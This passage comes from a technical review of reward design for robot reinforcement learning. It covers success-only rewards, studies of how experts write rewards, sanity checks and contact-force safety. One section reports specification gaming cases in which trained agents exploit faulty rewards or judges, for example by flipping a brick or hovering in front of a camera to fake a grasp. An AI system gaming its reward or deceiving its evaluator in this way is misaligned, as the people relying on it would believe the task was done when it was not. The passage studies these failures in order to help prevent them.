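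The table shows selected results, each based on 100 trials. The comparison policy learned by imitation. For most tasks it had as many attempts and a similar number of corrections, but for flipping it learned from 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Training time | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
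| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

HIL-SERL's policies also completed the tasks faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6. The reward didn't need a separate term for speed, because discounting makes an earlier success worth more.

In an ablation on three of the tasks, the robot never succeeded without human demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts, never assembled the dashboard and flipped the object every time. The form of the reward stayed the same, so the differences came from how the robot found successful behavior. Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test a dense reward with the same human help, so their results do not show how much it would have added. They kept one hand-written term in the reward,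 a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily.

HIL-SERL did worse in a later test by another group. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on three new tasks with a physical arm, again using a classifier to judge success. It succeeded in 98% of attempts at pressing a bell, 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag. Their own method, OHP-RL, trains the policy to prefer the person's action over the one it replaced, especially where that action still appears better. It reached 100%, 70% and 68% on the same tasks.

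With the same kind of success reward, the results also depended heavily on how the supervisor corrected the robot. In the standard setup, the supervisor brought the robot back near the desired path. When the supervisor only moved it to a safe area, success on the sandbag task fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% for SILRI, a method that imitates the corrections more closely.

Mo and colleagues also found learning harder when success was less clear from the images or could take several forms. *ReF-HIL* (2026) continues work on this approach, using 20 demonstrations and human corrections for each of five physical tasks.

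### Outcome rewards for pretrained policies

A robot can also start reinforcement learning with useful skills. A vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, first learns by imitating many demonstrations. If it then succeeds at least occasionally, reinforcement learning can improve it with little more than a label for success or failure.

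*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo et al., 2025) gave a vision-language-action model a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, as judged by the simulator. It trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts from the same starting state. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

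The starting skill is therefore crucial. A policy that succeeds 17% of the time has about a 78% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with about 8% for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time. Li and colleagues skip groups in which all attempts have the same outcome and make the actions more random during training. Each of their three changes to improve exploration raised success by 10 to 15 percentage points on LIBERO-Long, the benchmark also used for AtomicRL.

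With one demonstration per task, imitation alone reached a 17.1% success rate on LIBERO-Long. Adding reinforcement learning with a success signal raised this to 91.7%, higher than the 86.5% that imitation reached with the full set of demonstrations. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) also used GRPO and raised the average success rate on a wider set of LIBERO tasks from 42% to 98%.

The gains were smaller on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, where SimpleVLA-RL raised the average score from 38.3% to 68.8%. *dVLA-RL* (2026) lists SimpleVLA-RL's scores on individual tasks, which range from 39.6% to 94.2%.

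*eRLT* (2026) keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains with a reward of −1 per step until success, when the reward is 0. This is essentially the same reward as in the hindsight replay experiments, but here the pretrained model provides the early successes.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used outcome rewards on physical robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robots then practised tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Human feedback on the outcome of each attempt determined the reward, and experts sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

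A value function learns from these labelled attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that leads to a better outcome than predicted gets the mark "good" in the training data. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input, and this input is set to "good" when the policy runs on the robot. The outcome label is sparse, but the value function, a network trained on experience as in OmniReset, turns it into guidance for every step.

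On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These hardware results are strong, but they do not isolate the effect of a simple reward because they came from a combination of practice, corrections and a very large pretrained model.

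### Whether exploration is the real bottleneck

Yin and colleagues argue that poor exploration is the central obstacle in robot reinforcement learning, and that engineers often design detailed rewards to get around it. On this view, reward design is a bottleneck only when exploration is poor. Some of the earlier comparisons fit this explanation. Chopra and colleagues' untrained arm reached the object only with a dense reward. The policies in AtomicRL had already learned from demonstrations, and a dense reward raised their success rate by less than four percentage points.

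Tan and colleagues' experiments on physical robots suggest that reward design can matter even when exploration is good. Their robots had demonstrations and human corrections, much like HIL-SERL's, yet average success roughly halved when the researchers removed the policy-invariant form of the shaping, leaving a dense reward that favoured stopping early.

If a reward function gives more reward for hovering than for finishing the task, better exploration can make it more harmful, because an algorithm that searches more thoroughly is more likely to discover hovering and settle on it. Good exploration reduces the need for reward terms that guide learning, but the reward must still favour finishing the task.

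A reward for success alone avoids the hovering problem because hovering earns no reward, but it doesn't specify how the robot should do the task. In one of the SimpleVLA-RL tasks, the demonstrations showed the robot picking up a can and placing it beside a pot. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can there instead, and the simulator counted this as success. Pushing may be a useful shortcut, or unacceptable if the can is fragile or the table scratches easily. An engineer who wants the robot to lift the can has to make lifting part of the success test or add another reward term.

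In all these systems, people still do much of the work that a detailed reward would otherwise do:

| System | What decides success | Main human work besides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| OmniReset | Position and orientation thresholds in the simulator | Starting states, robot control and transfer to hardware |
| Hindsight replay | Distance threshold in the simulator | A way to substitute goals, and a grasped starting state |
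| HIL-SERL | Classifier trained on images | Examples of success and failure, demonstrations, corrections and resets |
| SimpleVLA-RL | The simulator's success check | Demonstrations for the pretrained model, and the simulated tasks |
| Physical Intelligence's system | Human labels | Demonstrations, outcome labels and corrections |

OmniReset needs no human demonstrations to train its simulated policies, but its appendix describes many other design choices. Large actions made the robot move wildly and fail to learn, so Yin and colleagues kept the actions small. They allowed larger movements in one direction of wrist rotation to encourage twisting, which matters for screwing in the table leg. This guides the policy toward a task through the robot's controls rather than its reward. Training with realistic joint friction from the start often failed, so they introduced friction only after the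 policy had learned the task. For the physical robot, they trained several policies and chose the one that was most robust to random errors in its actions.

Some of this work, such as a pretrained model or a program that generates starting states, can be reused for many tasks, but other work has to be repeated for each one. With HIL-SERL, collecting the examples takes minutes, but someone has to stay with the robot during training, which usually lasts one to two and a half hours. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Luo, Xu and colleagues measured whether their approach takes less human time than tuning a dense reward for the same task.

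## Studies of experts writing rewards

Studies of how people write reward functions, and where they go wrong, have mostly used toy problems and autonomous driving. Only one of them asked people to tune a reward for a robot arm.

Experts usually design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Half had most recently done so for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined the reward by trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward that someone else had written. Thirteen had changed the reward because training stalled at a poor result, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Only two had used the reward to score example attempts, which requires no training.

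### A toy world with a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues studied this process in Hungry Thirsty, a 4-by-4 or 6-by-6 grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and a meal relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water relieves thirst, which returns with a 10% chance at each step. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

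The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] restates the task metric. Raising the second number above the first is a form of shaping, because it encourages the agent to drink, which it must do before it can eat. The world is far simpler than any manipulation task, but its simplicity let the researchers try thousands of rewards and calculate the best policy for a given reward.

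### Rewards that suit one setup

For the first experiment, Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the rewards by total steps without hunger during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and ranked the rewards again.

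A second experiment compared Q-learning, PPO, and two other algorithms that use neural networks, A2C and DDQN. Neural networks take longer to train, so this experiment used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the user study described below.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

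| Setups compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
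| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even the highest value, 0.25, corresponds to only 62.5%.

Booth and colleagues call this problem reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward is overfit to a setup if some other reward does worse in that setup but better on average across a wider range of algorithms, settings and tasks. For example, agents trained with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 6 at 0.99, in 1,000 further runs per setting.

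Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] at first gave 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. When the researchers repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the gap shrank by almost half. This noise also lowers tau, because even two identical experiments would not rank the rewards identically. The published correlations don't include one between repeats of the same setup, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

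The retests also give some support to simple rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which depends only on hunger and is therefore a rescaled version of the task metric. Over 1,000 runs, it did at least as well at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had ranked first at those values. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. At a higher learning rate, however, the hunger-only reward did clearly worse than a shaped one.

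Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can distort comparisons even when every algorithm uses that reward, which was not the case in the Meta-World results that mixed two sets of rewards. If an engineer tunes a reward with PPO and then uses it to compare PPO with SAC, PPO has an advantage. Similarly, removing a component of the algorithm in an ablation may lower performance only because the engineer tuned the reward with that component in place.

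### Thirty people with an hour each

For the user study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US universities who had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. The researchers call the participants experts, but 17 were PhD students, five master's students, seven undergraduates and one a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train at least three agents and submit the best combination. The ten whose agents performed best would receive a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the larger grid, so the other 18 used the smaller one.

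The researchers checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy with value iteration, which works out the value of every state in a small world. This distinguishes a faulty reward from a failure to learn. The best policy performed the task as well as possible for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that did not encode the task in every layout.

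Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They retrained all of each person's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of these algorithms, a discarded reward gave at least four more steps without hunger per episode than the submitted one. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) met this test. P20, for example, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 such steps per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

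The 68% figure is probably too high. The test compared a typical submitted reward with three discarded rewards under each of three algorithms, and a worse result in any one of these roughly nine comparisons counted as overfitting. The test also ignored which algorithm each participant had used, so it did not establish that the submitted reward was better with that algorithm, as the definition of overfitting requires. When Booth and colleagues average the results over the three algorithms in an appendix, 11 of 24 participants (46%) count as overfitting.

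### Scoring each state without adding up

Participants spoke aloud while they worked, and the transcripts suggest why so many rewards were faulty. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, worth 1, and being both was worst, worth −1. P25 also thought thirst was worse than hunger, and so assigned 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own.

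Adding up the rewards for one trip shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest 4 by 4 layout, and the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way to the food.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, free of thirst | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat, and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk to the water, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
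| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |

An agent that spends the same 29 steps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 8.7 in total. Even if thirst returned in one of every ten steps, it would still earn about 4.9. The task metric, however, gives 10 for the trip and nothing for drinking.

Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not quite fix the reward. The trip would then earn −0.35, still less than the 0 for drinking, because the walk back to the water loses as much reward as the nine good meals earn. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem and concluded that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large.

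Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values as P25 did, by judging how good each state seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet P23's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. The earlier reward functions that favoured hovering rather than finishing the task contain the same mistake.

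Professional engineers with weeks to design a reward might do better than students with an hour, but their job is also harder. A reward for a robot arm usually has more than four numbers, and value iteration can't calculate the best policy for a task with continuous positions and contact forces.

### Checks that need no training

An engineer can find some of these mistakes by calculating the return of a few imagined attempts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight such sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the papers closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. Six of the checks test for problems in the reward itself and apply directly to manipulation. The examples below are invented.

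| Problem | Example for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for staying near the object change which policy is best |
| Wrong order of preference | Breaking a glass earns more than leaving it on the table |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | A fast grasp earns more on average, although it drops one object in three |
| Loophole | The arm lifts and drops the object repeatedly to collect a lifting bonus |
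| Missing outcome | No term measures grip force, so crushing the object costs nothing |
| Redundant terms | Penalties for collisions and for contact force both count the same impact |

The other two checks concern how researchers design and report rewards. One is a warning against tuning the reward by trial and error, which all eight teams that described their design process had done. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms that are kept separate from the real objective, or when watching the robot changes the designer's idea of good behaviour. The other check is whether a paper fully describes the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending an episode. Only one of the ten papers did, although each of these can change which policy is best.

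Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane. To test whether the rewards ranked outcomes in the right order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the car that crashed a higher return. Knox illustrates the cause in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* with a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing. It ends with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

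The same test works for a pick-and-place reward. Suppose an arm earns up to 4 points for carrying an object toward a bin and 10 more for placing it there, while a collision subtracts 3 points and ends the episode. An arm that never moves scores 0. One that collides halfway scores 2 − 3 = −1, which is correctly lower. But one that collides after 90% of the way scores 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, which is wrongly higher than the score for staying still. Raising the penalty to 5 fixes this, because progress toward the bin earns at most 4 points.

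The next check is for risk. With the new penalty, success earns 14 and a collision halfway earns −3. If p is the chance of success, trying and staying still are equally good when

14p − 3(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 3/17, or about 18%. This reward therefore favours trying even if four attempts in five end in a collision. If the engineer would rather leave the arm idle than accept more than one collision in 100 attempts, the penalty has to be about 1,388.

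The driving rewards failed this check badly. None of the nine set a higher safety standard than the researchers' rough estimate of how safely a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this comparison doesn't apply.

A very large penalty can make training fail, as it did with the drone. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves. The engineer also has to check whether the training code alters the reward. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, the penalty of 1,388 is reduced to 1.

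The failure rates come from driving papers and may not hold for manipulation. The comparison with doing nothing also needs more thought when applied to a robot arm. A parked car is safe, but an arm that stops while holding a heavy part over someone's hands is unsafe, and an idle arm on a production line costs money.

### Tuning one scene at a time

A reward that works in one layout often fails in another, as it did for 11 of the 30 participants in Hungry Thirsty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method that lets people tune a separate reward for each scene and then combines the results.

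They tested the method with a simulated Jaco, an arm with seven joints, moving through a room with a person, a vase and a table. The reward had four weights, for the gripper's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Sixty people recruited online adjusted the weights with sliders until the arm's path came close to a target path on the screen. Each person did this both with one reward for all scenes and with a separate reward for each scene.

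The arm still needs a single reward for new scenes. Ratner and colleagues treat each written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as an exact definition of it. They assume that a designer usually writes rewards that make the arm behave well in the scene at hand. If the designer's true reward is θ, the probability of writing a reward w in a given scene is proportional to

exp(β × the return, under θ, of the path that w produces)

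Here β describes how reliable the designer is. At β = 0, the written reward carries no information, and at high values the designer almost always picks a reward that produces the best path.

Suppose the arm can pass a vase closely or at a distance, and half of the rewards a designer could write lead to each path. Candidate A, which protects the vase, gives the distant path a value of 2 and the close one 0. Candidate B, which favours short paths, gives the distant path 0 and the close one 1. The designer writes a reward that produces the distant path. With β = 1, the probability of writing such a reward is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 if A is the true reward and 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27 if B is. If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second scene with the same result raises it to 91%.

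The real method does this for a continuous range of weights. It multiplies the probabilities from all the scenes, draws a sample of plausible true rewards and plans with their average. The designer's weights matter only through the path they produce, so weights of 1 and 3 in one scene don't conflict with weights of 10 and 30 in another. A scene without a vase gives no information about the vase's weight, so that information has to come from other scenes.

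In the arm study, participants finished significantly faster when they tuned scenes separately, and they found separate tuning easier. The combined reward also produced better paths in new scenes. Averaged over this study and a similar one in a grid world, separate tuning took 51.4% less time and lowered regret, the return lost compared with the best path, by 69.8%. Separate tuning still led to lower regret when Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single reward, so the inference alone does not explain the benefit.

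In further grid-world tests, separate tuning helped most when each scene contained some but not all of the relevant features. It did better with three or four of the five features per scene, and the methods were about equal with two or all five. Separate tuning saved time with five scenes, but the time difference was not significant with three, seven or nine.

This is the only study here in which people tuned a reward for an arm, but a planning program, not reinforcement learning, calculated the arm's path from the weights. Participants could therefore see the effect of a change without training a policy, and they had no exploration problem to solve. They also saw the target path, whereas an engineer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

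### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

The order-of-preference check gives a yes or no for each pair of attempts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded attempts, the engineer calculates the return of each attempt under a proposed reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

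(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This is a version of Kendall's tau, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

In the paper's driving example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, returns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would do the opposite. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so a disagreement about safety lowers the score as much as a trivial one.

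Adding a potential-based shaping term does not change the coefficient if the attempts start from the same distribution of states and have no time limit, because the added terms form a telescoping sum. An engineer can therefore use the coefficient to judge the objective even when the reward includes this kind of shaping.

Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient by choosing between pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and an "expert" ranking of 12 attempts, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task metric, so it had none of the errors a person might make.

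Designing a reward from scratch proved harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. All participants could see the return of each example attempt, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained with those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. Because the groups were so small, both averages are uncertain by almost 20 percentage points. Participants who saw the coefficient made only slightly fewer adjustments, averaging 44 compared with 50.

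Automated systems can run a similar check before training. CARD, for example, stores earlier attempts and tests whether a new reward ranks successes above failures, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). The check relies only on success labels, so it cannot detect a reward that favours an unwanted way of succeeding.

Detecting that requires human judgment, and people don't always agree. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the task was complete, but only 0.54 for whether the robot moved as they would expect. A reward that matches one person's ranking of an arm's movements may therefore match a colleague's much less well.

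## Unintended behaviour: reported cases and measured contact forces

Researchers found some of the faulty rewards described so far by calculating which policy would earn the most. They have also reported trained policies that earned a high return through unintended behaviour, which they call reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe several examples from a collection of about 60. Many of the 60 come from video games and simulated creatures, and only a handful involve a robot arm or hand.

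### Cases and their causes

The best-known manipulation case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm received a reward of 0.25 per step for grasping the brick. The reward function counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, because Popov and colleagues assumed that only a held brick could be that high. In one version, the code measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over.

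According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward measured the wrong point on the brick, its underside, which faces up after a flip. They suggest a stricter test of success that requires the brick's top to be above its underside and its underside to line up with the top of the other brick. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the collection, describes a similar fault in the reward for a simulated pancake-making robot. The robot earned reward for the time the pancake spent off the ground, so it threw the pancake as high as it could. In Scoop-and-Toss, the robot that flung its cube away was also rewarded for height, regardless of where the cube was going.

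The reward for a subgoal can also be too high relative to the reward for the next stage. Popov and colleagues report that their arm sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A stacked brick gave a reward of 1 per step, four times that of a held brick, so stacking gave more total reward to an arm that could do it reliably, but not to one that was still learning. Suppose 100 steps remain and placing the brick takes 5 steps without reward. Ignoring discounting, holding the brick yields a total reward of 25. Trying to stack it yields 95 if it works and nothing if the brick falls, so trying is better only if it works more than 26% of the time.

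The best policy under this reward therefore did what the designers wanted, but training got stuck before reaching it. Popov and colleagues solved the problem by adding a reward that rose as the held brick approached the stacking position. In later tests, their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated attempts.

In other cases, the designers left a condition unstated because it seemed obvious. The same arm sometimes learned a grasp that lifted the brick but was unsuitable for stacking it, and nothing in the grasping reward ruled this out. The success test for the humanoid that threw its package to the goal checked only where the package ended up. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a simulated arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled so that it could not open or close. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies and selects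 whole behaviours and does not learn from a reward at each step, to search for ways to move a small box. The search found a fast sweep across the table that hit the box with just enough force to push the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly in the gripper.

Flaws in a simulator can make even a very simple reward fail. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* describes a simulated pushing task with the same kind of sparse reward as the hindsight replay experiments. In 2018 a user reported on GitHub that an arm trained with hindsight replay had brought the block to the goal by moving the table. The reward had no shaping terms that could have caused this, but it depended on the table staying still, which the simulator did not enforce.

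In a second case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor of an arm that was supposed to reach a point in the air. The evolutionary search took five times as long as before, and the researchers found the fault only by watching the arm move. They could have missed it if they had checked only whether the search eventually succeeded.

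A sensor or a judge can also mistake failure for success. In a 2017 experiment on learning from human feedback, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a similar failure with an image classifier as the judge. An arm, apparently a simulated one, was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It moved into an odd position that was absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier output a 100% probability of success although the object was not on the marker.

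None of these arm and hand cases caused damage, because they happened in simulation. The collection also includes physical robots, but the ones that learned from a reward were wheeled. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backward, because it had no bumpers at the back.

### What a list of cases cannot show

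The reported cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced the collection, describes it as drawn from existing lists and focused on clear hacks rather than policies that are merely poor. The collection doesn't count rewards that worked as intended. Popov and colleagues mention their three failures in a single sentence and don't say how many training runs each affected.

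In Booth and colleagues' survey, 7 of 24 practitioners had changed a reward because of a loophole. This is the closest thing to a rate, but it counts people who remembered a loophole, not training runs that contained one.

The collection probably also favours failures that are funny and easy to see on video. A robot that presses too hard while completing its task looks normal and has a high success rate, so researchers may never notice the problem. Designers also often don't publish failures that they fix within an hour.

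Krakovna and colleagues argue that reward design will matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm is more likely to find an intricate loophole. This is plausible, but single cases are not enough to test it. Testing it would require training weaker and stronger algorithms on the same faulty reward and comparing how often each one exploited it.

Details can also change when people retell a case. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna and colleagues describe the Lego arm as earning reward for the height of the brick's underside. One reader asked why the arm didn't then raise the upside-down brick further by putting it on top of the other one. A reply under the LessWrong copy of the post corrected the description. The reward was a fixed amount for getting the underside above 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing and flipping the brick was the easiest way to get the reward.

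### What changes on a physical robot

A reward function covers only the quantities that the engineer includes, but a physical robot affects others too. Suppose an arm is rewarded for keeping a peg close to a hole, and the peg jams. The reward doesn't penalize pushing harder, and in a typical simulator the motors don't overheat and the parts don't crack. On a physical arm, pushing harder heats the motors, wears the gears and may break the part. It can also injure someone whose hand is in the way.

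Training can also be dangerous, because an untrained policy tries many actions that the finished policy would avoid. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) warns that exploration in assembly tasks can easily produce large, destructive contact forces. It uses a separate program to limit the force the robot can command, whatever the policy outputs. The limit is high while the arm moves freely and drops as soon as the force sensor detects contact. This protects the equipment even before the policy has learned from any penalty.

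A policy can also depend on details of simulated contact that don't match real contact. Simulators usually treat objects as perfectly rigid and approximate the forces between them. If a policy learns to hold a part by its very edge because the simulated friction is slightly too high, the real part will slip. Krakovna and colleagues describe exploiting a simulator bug as one instance of a broader problem, a false assumption about the world. Training without a simulator can involve such assumptions too.

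### Contact force when taking an object from a hand

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how the reward affects contact force in a task where contact is unavoidable. A UR3e, a small industrial arm, takes an object such as a screw from a person's open palm. They trained the arm with SAC in simulation, where the hand was a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg. They treated 50 newtons (N), about the weight of a 5 kg object, as the highest safe force on the hand.

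The reward has four parts. The reach term subtracts the distance to the hand at each step and adds 500 when the gripper makes contact. The force term rewards gentle contact. The jerk term discourages sudden changes in movement, and the proximity term encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones near it. Mulkana and colleagues trained policies with five combinations of weights and tested them in 1,000 simulated episodes.

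| Reach weight | Force weight | Jerk weight | Proximity weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 52% of rollouts |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over 50 N in 13%, with no loss of speed |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overcautious movement |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Steadier speed, but still too abrupt near the hand |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Over 50 N in 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 N |

The reach-only reward produced the highest return and also the most dangerous policy. Returns from different reward functions are comparable only if the same rule is used to score every policy, so the force measurements are better evidence. About half of all contacts exceeded the safe limit, and an engineer who watched only the return would have had no warning of this.

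The published formula for the force term has one case for forces up to 50 N and another for forces above it. Both simplify to the same expression:

force term = 50 − F

where F is the contact force in newtons. Nothing special therefore happens at 50 N. With a force weight of 1, a contact at 10 N earns 500 + 40 = 540 points, one at 60 N earns 490 and one at 200 N still earns 350. The reward favours gentler contact at every level, but it never makes a 60 N contact worse than no contact at all.

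The formula may also explain why a larger force weight made the arm overcautious. The discount factor is 0.99, so reaching the hand one step later reduces the reward by about 1%. With a force weight of 1, a 10 N contact earns 540 points, so a one-step delay loses 5.4 points and is worthwhile only if it lowers the force by more than about 5.4 N. With a weight of 2, the same contact earns 580 points and each newton subtracts 2, so lowering the force by 2.9 N is enough to justify the delay.

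Yet the best reward in the table also has a force weight of 2. That weight probably worked here because the proximity term rewards the arm for moving quickly at first and slowing down only near the hand. Whether a penalty is too heavy therefore depends on the other terms, as it did in the drone experiments. Mulkana and colleagues did not try the jerk and proximity terms with a force weight of 1, so the table does not show whether the heavier weight was necessary.

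A violation rate of 0.2% is low for an experiment but may be too high for daily use. At that rate, a robot performing 500 handovers a day would exceed 50 N about once a day. Mulkana and colleagues also found that the policy alone could not guarantee safety once they added randomness to its actions, so they did not rely on it in tests with people.

A safety filter added for those tests limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. With an assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, this corresponds to a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces it without changing the direction. In 360 handovers with twelve participants and five objects, the force on the hand always stayed below 10 N, and it stayed below 7 N in 95% of the trials.

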